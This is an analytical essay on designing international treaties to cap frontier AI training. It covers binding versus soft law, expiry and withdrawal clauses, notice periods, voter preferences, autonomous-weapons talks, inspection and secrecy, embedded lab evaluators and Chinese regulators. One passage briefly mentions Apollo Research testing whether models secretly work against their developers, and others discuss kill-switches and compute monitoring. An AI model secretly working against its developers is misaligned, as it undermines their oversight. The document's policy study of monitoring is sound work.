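A binding obligation is more credible because a state that breaks it damages its general reputation for keeping agreements. In return, the state gives up the freedom to change its mind. Precise wording makes violations easy to recognise and stops states from reading vague phrases in their own favour. Delegation to a third party stops an accused state from judging its own case, but the signatories cannot know what the third party will decide in ten years. Abbott and Snidal therefore saw delegation as the largest source of unforeseen sovereignty costs,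 especially where national security is at stake. SALT I fits their account because it was binding and precise but had no outside judge. The two superpowers monitored each other and took disputes to a joint commission.

| Agreement | Binding | Precise | Outside body with authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No | No | No |
| US–Chinese understanding on military AI | No | No | No |
| SALT I | Yes | Yes | No |
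| If Anyone Builds It draft | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A compute cap is fairly easy to state precisely because it is a number, but the right number keeps changing. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed recent proposals, under which caps would be revised regularly as algorithms improve. A 2023 draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have members meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, would revise them as often as every couple of months.

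The 2023 draft set its threshold at 10²¹ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, which Miotti co-wrote a year later, prohibits training only above 10²⁷ FLOP, a million times higher. The two plans differ in other ways, but a government could reasonably wonder what threshold the same experts would recommend after it had signed. Much of the control a government gives up in a compute treaty is probably control over later changes to the threshold. Drafters could preserve most of that control by requiring every member to approve each change, but any member could then block a reduction that the others thought urgent.

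A government may prefer soft law for reasons other than defending its authority. Abbott and Snidal point out that soft law is quicker to negotiate and lets states learn before they commit, which matters for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Companies have similar reasons to like it, as the voluntary White House accord suggests.

### Time limits and ways out

An expiry date makes a binding promise easier to accept. The superpowers wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely, but West Germany and Italy objected to renouncing nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final text required a conference after 25 years to decide how long the treaty should continue. In 1995 the members, who had by then had time to see whether their neighbours kept the promise, extended it indefinitely. A government that is unsure about the dangers of AI has a similar reason to prefer a short first term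 for an AI agreement.

Review conferences protect a reluctant member less than an expiry date does, because a member that dislikes a term has to persuade the others to change it and can't just wait for the treaty to lapse. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty meet every five years to discuss how it is working. In 2015 and 2022 they failed to agree on a final document, but the treaty stayed in force.

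An escape clause lets a state temporarily suspend a duty without leaving the agreement. In a trade agreement, it may let a government restore a tariff when imports surge. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that such clauses work only if using them carries a penalty. Suppose a tariff is worth 3 to a government in a normal year and 12 in a bad one. If the penalty is 2, the government will use the clause every year and the agreement will have no effect. If the penalty is 15, it will not use the clause even in a bad year. If the penalty is 6, it will use the clause only in bad years, and its partners can infer that the emergency is real.

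This device is poorly suited to a training cap, because a tariff ends when the government lifts it but a model trained during an emergency still exists afterwards. It would work better for limits on running models. For example, a treaty might let a country under cyberattack use extra chips for defence and require it to return to the limit a month later.

Governments can also agree to rules that start only when others join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it. The United States and China have signed but not ratified it, so thirty years later it is still not in force. An AI cap that required only those two countries to ratify would have fewer possible holdouts. Whichever ratified first would give up nothing until the other followed, so neither would have to fear being the only one to slow down. Once in force, though, the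 cap would limit their prerogatives as much as it would without this condition.

According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), withdrawal clauses should attract members in two ways. They let a state leave if circumstances change or other members depart, and a long notice period protects it from another member's sudden exit. These aims conflict because each state would like to be able to leave quickly while the others must give long notice.

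| Treaty | Term | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003; many states dispute that it was valid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
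| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; the treaty has since expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after an initial three | The United States left in 2020, rejoined, and gave notice again in 2025 |

North Korea shows how a state can shorten a treaty's notice period. In 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. Ten years later it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this by requiring the full notice period to start again after a suspension. They could also keep some of the treaty's limits in force for a time after a country leaves, much as the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a member withdraws.

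Omitting a withdrawal clause would not keep every member in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally cannot leave a treaty that is silent on withdrawal, but it can claim that circumstances have changed fundamentally. The other members may reject that claim, but the departing state would be training its model during the legal dispute.

### A proposal for ending a limit on frontier AI

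Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined nine treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none defines the conditions under which its work is done and it can end. They mostly regulate early withdrawal. Finke wanted to design such conditions for ending a compute cap that China and the members of NATO had signed. The proposal assumes that no member can switch off another's chips, so governments comply mainly to protect their reputations.

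Finke judges each possible way of relaxing the cap by four criteria. In order of importance, they are accuracy (whether the cap loosens when the danger has really fallen), preservation of sovereignty, verifiability (whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met) and precedent in earlier treaties. Sovereignty ranks second partly because a government's view of AI may change quickly, and the government may break the treaty if it has no lawful way under it to act on the new view.

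The ranking is a judgement that depends on what governments believe. Finke assumes that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and reasons that stronger fear makes them care less about sovereignty. In the nuclear case, states admitted international inspectors they might otherwise have found intolerable. In September 2026, Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. By Finke's reasoning, a government that shared Trump's view would care more about sovereignty than the ranking implies.

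No option for deciding when the cap should end does well on both accuracy and sovereignty. A right to withdraw preserves sovereignty but does not depend on whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a more accurate sign, but a council of experts judging when there had been enough might be more or less cautious than the governments that appointed them. The cap could instead be relaxed after a period without AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep it could deliberately cause one. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting for a jointly run global AI project. Finke thinks governments would hesitate to create something that could become more powerful than they are, and any country whose participation was essential could prolong the cap by staying out.

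Finke therefore recommends splitting the decision in two. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and would take effect only if the members agreed. If the members had not agreed after five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end.

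Finke's proposal is modeled on the ozone treaties but reverses their order. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, governments promised research and left restrictions to a later agreement, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion, Finke would put the restrictions in place at the start and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

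This arrangement would reassure a government that fears a permanent cap, but it favours whichever member most wants the cap to end. That member can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to expire. A government that wanted the cap to last would have to offer something in year five to keep the others in. Finke suggests that agreement by a chosen subset of members could be enough. This would stop one country from blocking the next phase, but it would also let the others outvote that country.

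Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke derives that figure from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months to complete. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train larger models by the time the outsider's site opened. *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) analysed 86 agreements, and four months is at the 28th percentile of their notice periods, so most of them require longer notice. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would omit the right to withdraw.

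### Whether easy exit empties a cap

A four-month notice period may give members enough time to respond to an outsider but too little to protect themselves from one another, because a cap on training does not necessarily stop a country from owning chips. A member could build a huge data centre, use it to serve customers, and give notice of withdrawal only when it was ready to train.

Suppose country A gives notice on 1 January and can start a very large run on 1 May. Country B gives notice the next day. If B has enough chips, it can start almost as soon as A. If it must first spend 12 months building a data centre, it starts eight months after A. A 12-month notice period would close that gap. But if an outsider could build a site in four months, the same notice period would hold every member back for eight months after the site opened.

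The right notice period therefore depends on whether members worry more about outsiders or about each other. The United States and China surely worry more about each other, which is a reason for a longer period than Finke's. The treaty could allow a shorter period when the threat comes from a country that has not signed.

The danger also grows with time. If chip stocks doubled every year while the ceiling stayed fixed, the largest training run a departing country could attempt would grow 32-fold in five years. Naval powers had more warning. Japan took about four years to build the battleship *Yamato*, twice the notice period in the Washington treaty.

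In 1996, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that many treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states usually comply with treaties, some of whom had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues called the amount of change a treaty demands its depth, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because members have more to gain by cheating. Anthropic, for instance, would probably have complied perfectly with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 without changing anything, so that record would be less impressive than perfect compliance with a ceiling of 10²⁴.

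Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states mostly break treaties because the rules are ambiguous or because they lack the means to comply, so help and discussion work better than punishment. This describes many environmental treaties well, but it gives little reason for optimism about limits on AI. A limit based on a count of operations is not very ambiguous, and a country that can build a frontier data centre can also afford to leave it idle.

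The Montreal Protocol is a better counterexample to the claim that easy exit makes a treaty shallow. It required members to phase out chemicals that whole industries depended on and let them leave on a year's notice after the first four years, but none has left. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the protocol, so leaving would have been expensive, and manufacturers found substitutes. The AI drafts copy the trade restrictions by denying chips to outsiders, but there is no substitute for frontier AI.

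The Soviet Union could have lawfully left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice. Instead it stayed and cheated in secret, which gave the other members no warning. This case suggests that a withdrawal clause may not be the weakest part of a treaty. Such a clause can give a dissatisfied government a reason to announce its intentions, though this helps only if the government expects to gain less from secret cheating than from leaving lawfully.

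The legal scholar Laurence Helfer has argued that the right to leave may also let governments accept stronger commitments than they would accept permanently. A leader who would never sign a permanent ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP might sign one that allows withdrawal. This argument is convincing if the other members can see a departure coming and respond before it matters, but not if a single training run could give the departing country an irreversible lead.

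### What voters want from an agreement

People who dislike an agreement in general may still support a version with different terms. Bechtel and Scheve (2013), in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. In the summer of 2012, they surveyed 2,500 Americans and 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each respondent saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and picked one from each pair. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed an agreement's chance of being chosen.

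The working paper *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012) found that cost affected support for an agreement most. Doubling the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP, which meant $107 a month for an American household at the higher level, lowered support by 10 percentage points. Compared with an agreement among 20 countries, one with 80 gained 9 points and one with 160 gained 15. Jordan's summary of the published study, *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (2013), puts the gain from 20 to 80 countries at about 15 points, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

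Across the four countries, respondents preferred an agreement with a low penalty for missing targets to one with no penalty, but medium and high penalties lowered support by 2 and 5 points. The low penalty raised support in France and Germany but not in the United Kingdom or the United States. In all four countries, respondents preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by their own government.

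That last result is evidence against the view that voters insist on national control. But people who were lukewarm about climate cooperation became less supportive when the monitor was the United Nations or Greenpeace, perhaps because they expected those organisations to push for larger cuts than they wanted. An American government that wanted an AI treaty might therefore lose fewer sceptical voters with a new technical commission than with a UN agency, even if both had the same powers.

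Jordan reports that changes in design together raised American support from 29% to 47% and turned majority rejection into majority acceptance in the other three countries. The better design still lacked majority support in the United States, whose consent an AI cap would need.

The results on participation transfer less well to AI. Respondents reacted more to the number of countries in an agreement than to those countries' share of emissions. An AI cap would depend on its members' share of frontier training, and a treaty with 160 members but without the United States and China would leave out nearly all of it. Voters might still find the long list of members reassuring. People who behaved reciprocally in a separate game with real gift cards were almost twice as sensitive to participation, which suggests that many would support restraint only if others showed it too. With AI they would have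 an extra reason to insist on this, since a country that ignored the cap could gain a military advantage, unlike one that ignored a climate agreement.

Bechtel and Scheve did not vary how long an agreement lasted or whether a country could leave, so their experiment can't show whether voters value the right to leave as much as governments seem to. An experiment on AI agreements could vary both, along with who sets the ceiling, to show whether public opinion is an obstacle to delegation.

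### The talks on autonomous weapons

In October 2026, 163 states at the UN General Assembly supported a call to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Five states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026).

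In November the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, any of which can block a decision, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. The chair had proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of work on non-binding guidelines, according to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused even the word "negotiate". On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. A group of government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

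Washington and Moscow let through a text on the same subject a month after voting against the earlier one. The weapons that the rules might cover had not changed much, so the text's softer form apparently made it acceptable. Neither government gave anything up, because the experts must work by consensus and either can still block the result. Voting no in New York also had few consequences for them, whereas blocking the text in Geneva would have made them responsible for ending more than a decade of talks.

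The concession to the other side was also small. Under the mandate that members adopted in 2023 (reprinted in United Nations, 2025), the experts already had to draft elements of an instrument without settling its nature. Three years later, they can now draft the instrument itself, but its legal force is still undecided. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year" (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

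The United States defended soft law on practical grounds rather than sovereignty. The Bulgarian report *Машина не трябва да решава дали човек да умре*, citing Newsweek, describes a US paper which argued that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as technology changed. A treaty, it argued, would create one set of rules for states that ratified it and another for those that did not. The paper also argued that existing humanitarian law already applied and that autonomous functions could make some attacks safer for civilians.

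Binding rules can also be updated quickly, although the American concern about speed is reasonable. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority can tighten the schedule for phasing out a chemical, and the change binds every member without new ratifications. A similar procedure for autonomous weapons would meet the American objection, but it would also let other countries outvote the United States. If the United States rejected the procedure for that reason, speed would not have been its main concern.

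Governments that want binding rules could instead leave the Geneva process. Supporters of a ban on landmines did so in the 1990s and concluded a treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China have never joined. The ban still protected many people, because most of its members were able to lay mines and stopped doing so. An AI cap without the United States and China, the two leading countries, would restrain hardly anyone close to crossing it, so its supporters have much more reason than the landmine ban's supporters did to accept softer terms if these bring both countries in.

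## Inspection, secrecy and access to labs

Softer terms might bring the United States and China into an AI agreement, but each would still need to check that the other was complying. Inspections can be harder to accept than the limit itself, because a ceiling on training compute restricts only the largest runs, while an inspector checking it may also see military data centres and trade secrets. A government that refuses inspectors may be protecting those secrets, hiding a violation or defending its right to decide who enters its territory, and outsiders often can't tell which.

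### The conflict between transparency and security

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why states so rarely limit their weapons, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side inspect.

In the model, one state could secretly build a weapon while another state monitors it. The monitoring state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret programme costs 1 a year, has a 10% chance of success each year and would be worth 50 if it worked, while the concessions are worth 10. A year of cheating then has an expected gain of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. The cheating state loses the concessions if the programme succeeds, because the new weapon becomes obvious, or if it fails but is detected. If the chance of detecting a failed programme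 is d, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9d) × 10, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once d reaches one third.

The watching state needs no inspectors if satellites and spies already give it a one-in-three chance of detecting cheating. Otherwise the other state has to let inspectors in, and the more they see, the more they learn that would help in a war. At some point the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. If that point comes at a 50% chance of detection, both states can accept inspections with a chance between a third and a half. If it comes at 25%, no inspections will satisfy both, and they go on arming although both would prefer to stop.

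The necessary chance of detection rises with the gain from cheating. If the secret weapon were worth 80 instead of 50, the chance would have to be two thirds. A government that expects one hidden training run to give its rival a decisive lead will want very thorough inspections.

In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust therefore prevents an agreement only when the inspections that would resolve it are dangerous. But the model includes only military reasons for refusing inspectors, so we can't conclude from it that prerogatives don't matter.

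Iraq's behaviour before the 2003 war is a good test of the two motives. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, publicly citing its sovereignty and dignity. Coe and Vaynman point out that almost all the obstruction was at sites connected with Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. A government defending sovereignty in general would have had less reason to be so selective. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

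A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would show how far its stocks of war material had fallen, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it. A country with unreliable AI chips, or a smaller lead than its rivals believe, would have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

Better inspection rules can sometimes resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. The 1987 treaty instead allowed close monitoring of a missile factory, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing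 the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also had less reason to refuse by then, because they had concluded that their military was using secrecy mostly to hide its own incompetence.

### Where AI fits among dual-use technologies

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) identifies two properties that make a technology with both civilian and military uses hard to inspect. The first is how difficult it is to tell the uses apart, which determines how much inspectors need to see. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (its "integration"), which determines how much inspectors would learn beyond what they need.

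Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is isolated from other military activity, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about the army. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviets would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, but they did not raise concerns about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. With drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology, civilian and military uses are also hard to tell apart, and the technology is not isolated. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the dead zone. Among the 24 technologies they studied, the only agreement they found in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

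Coe and Vaynman expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, since military and civilian systems look alike and both will be everywhere. Their prediction is convincing for a ban on particular military uses, but less so for a ceiling on training compute, which covers every large run, so nobody has to find out what a run is for. They mention that the great powers of the 1930s could similarly have limited tanks without inspectors by banning all motor vehicles, at an enormous cost to their economies. A compute ceiling would also give up some civilian benefits to make cheating easier to see.

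*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology. A training cluster is large, uses a lot of power and depends on a few suppliers, but it may serve customers one day and an intelligence agency the next. Someone checking the size of a training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work.

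### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

In 1997 the United States accepted international inspectors in its chemical plants. Four years later it refused them in its biological facilities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to declare plants that handle certain listed chemicals and to admit inspectors. It also lets a member demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of any site in another member's territory. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American producers, advised negotiators for years and helped test inspection methods. Under the convention's managed access rules, a site can cover equipment, put away papers, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals. If a site closes off an area, the government must make every reasonable effort to demonstrate compliance in another way.

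The association then urged the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a financial motive, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the association estimated that up to $600 million of exports were at risk. Congress also kept some control through a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis.

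Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Their draft required declarations from biodefence laboratories and some production sites, random visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would endanger business and biodefence secrets and do little to catch cheats.

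The technology explains part of the contrast, because inspectors see less evidence of cheating and more commercial secrets in a biological facility than in a chemical one. A chemical arsenal usually takes tonnes of identifiable substances, which a test can detect without revealing a company's recipe. A biological weapon can start from a tiny culture in equipment that also makes vaccines, and its makers can sterilise that equipment before inspectors arrive. A sample from a biological facility may also contain the microbial strain that a company's whole business depends on.

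The chemical weapons treaty and the draft biological weapons protocol both included managed access, so that provision does not explain the difference between them. Inspectors could still learn something useful at a chemical plant after the company had covered its equipment, but the same restrictions left them with much less at a biological plant. This strengthened the American complaint that visits would prove little.

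The American pharmaceutical companies had also done less to shape the rules, and they opposed random visits. They faced no comparable trade penalty if the protocol failed, so it gave them extra risk and very little benefit.

The American government itself had more to hide in biology than in chemical weapons, which it had already decided to destroy. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret biodefence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials said the work was defensive and legal, but foreign inspectors might have disagreed.

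Politics may have mattered as much as any of this. A new administration that disliked several treaties had just taken office, and Daley notes that the talks also involved disputes over export controls. Still, a general objection to foreign inspectors can't explain why the United States accepted them in one industry but not in another.

For AI, the chemical case suggests bringing labs, cloud companies and chipmakers into the drafting early, so that they can test which checks they can accept. They would also have a reason to support the treaty if staying out meant losing chips or customers. But the companies may write rules that reveal too little.

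### What AI monitoring would expose

Koopmanschap and Barten found chip registries and on-site inspectors in seven of the eight AI proposals they compared. Four include a hardware kill-switch that would let another party halt a run, and four require an authority's approval before training. The table ranks the main options from 1 (least) to 6 (most). The ranks are rough because much depends on the details.

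| Measure | What it exposes | Decision power it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | 1: number and location of chips | 1: only a duty to report |
| Hardware that lets others halt a run | 2: little beyond whether the chips are running | 6: outsiders can stop the work |
| Declared data centres and large runs | 3: capacity and timing of projects | 2: a duty to report in advance |
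| Meters, or records made by the chips | 4: how hard the chips work, and when | 3: outsiders choose and check the equipment |
| Approval before training | 5: research plans, perhaps code | 5: outsiders can say no |
| Inspectors on site who can rerun declared work | 6: staff, layout, code and data | 4: outsiders enter but can't stop a run |

A registry of commercial chips would not reveal much. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. A registry that covered military chips would be much more sensitive.

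A government's choice between inspectors and a kill-switch gives negotiators a way to find out what it is protecting. A government that mainly fears espionage should prefer the kill-switch, which exposes little information but transfers the most power. One that mainly wants to keep control over decisions should prefer inspectors, who expose the most information but decide fairly little. The test is imperfect because a rival could also use the switch to disable military computing at the start of a war.

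A government could avoid both problems by switching off some chips itself and letting monitors confirm that they stay off. Idle chips run no training code that monitors could see, and nobody abroad controls the power supply. The government would lose the use of those chips.

Inspecting chips while they run requires something like the missile sensor of 1987, but designed to show only that a run was below the ceiling. Daley calls this property filterability and wants the inspected country to be able to check what monitors collect and keep. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state.

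Reports that look harmless individually can reveal a good deal when a rival combines them. A series of them might show how often a lab runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the general point that technologies that improve treaty monitoring can also improve espionage. Progress in AI therefore won't necessarily make inspections easier to accept.

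How much certainty to require is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that neither number came from seismology. Governments that fear spying reveal less, treaty opponents use the remaining doubt to demand stricter checks, and those checks increase the fear of spying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, detection only has to be likely enough that cheating is not worth the risk, which partly answers these opponents. Detection also has to come early, because discovering an illegal training run after the lab has trained and copied the model would prevent very little.

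A neutral agency could in theory see everything and report only whether a country complied. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other hadn't infiltrated it, which is difficult after Iraq. They would also struggle to agree on an agency while the US rejects the UN-led rules that China favours.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access in September and have begun admitting them, which is a small, voluntary form of inspection. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these embedded evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk directly to staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

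Two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they learned to competitors. The talks covered safeguards such as having lab employees observe evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Anthropic replied that the account didn't fit all its discussions and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole reports.

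The first agreements give evaluators a lot of access, though less than employees have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, describes its work in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
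|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Offices, company hardware and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and some researchers |
| Restrictions | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; OpenAI must know before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
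| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, describes the restrictions on Apollo's contact with staff. In it, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI's other pilots are also limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one with six weeks on site to review one set of internal tests.

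In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but finds that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman promised. In a later post, thezvi says the labs fall short because they have intellectual property to protect, even if they have nothing else to hide.

Secrecy and inspection conflict because the same facts can matter to a competitor and to a safety evaluator. For instance, a model's architecture affects how far people can follow its reasoning, but METR can't see the architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what can be too commercially sensitive to publish. A compute ceiling would require every lab to report that kind of information to somebody, though not necessarily to the public.

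These terms resemble managed access, in that the lab conceals some things and the evaluator can say publicly how that limits the findings. But unlike chemical companies, the labs choose their own inspectors. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with the lab, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

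The labs are cautious largely because they want to protect their secrets. Anthropic lets METR publish without approval, but newer partners need approval and see less. Anthropic would probably not give METR that freedom if it objected to outside judgement itself. Public pressure may have helped, since Anthropic had made its promise publicly and would have been embarrassed to break it. But these agreements, like the White House accord, don't let an outsider delay a model's release.

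Staff may also be unsure what they can tell outside evaluators, and those who fear for their jobs will tell them less. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

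### Regulators in China

*A Narrow Path*, the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, would have each country create an AI regulator with adequate independence from politics and the power to stop training runs, revoke licences and even dissolve companies. This fits China poorly, because Chinese regulators belong to a state led by the Communist Party and often enforce rules in campaigns that follow the Party's priorities. A Chinese AI regulator could hardly stop a lab that the leadership wanted to succeed.

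Local government is a second weak point. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected local industry by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Cities and provinces now compete for AI labs and data centres, so their officials might shield a favoured company in the same way.

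A treaty could instead require competent regulators and results that outsiders can verify. The suggested model is China's civil nuclear industry, where agencies within Party-led ministries work alongside international inspectors. Central inspection teams could bypass local officials, and the Party committees inside technology companies could help enforce the rules. Foreign experts could offer training and equipment, which would let them see local practice without accusing anyone.

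This redesign would probably make a cap easier for Beijing to accept. To create an independent regulator, the Party would have to change how it governs, which is a larger intrusion on its prerogatives than a limit on training runs. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to name a national authority, but not an independent one, and China has hosted hundreds of inspections under the treaty. The nuclear precedent is weaker because China, as a recognised nuclear power, chooses which civilian facilities to offer for inspection.

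Central control helps only while the central government wants the cap to work. If Beijing decided to cheat, no Chinese regulator could expose it, so other countries would need more scrutiny of their own. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find such scrutiny especially dangerous, because inspectors there can discover things that a free press would already have published elsewhere. China might therefore accept meters at declared data centres more readily than inspectors who question officials, even if both were equally likely to catch an illegal run.
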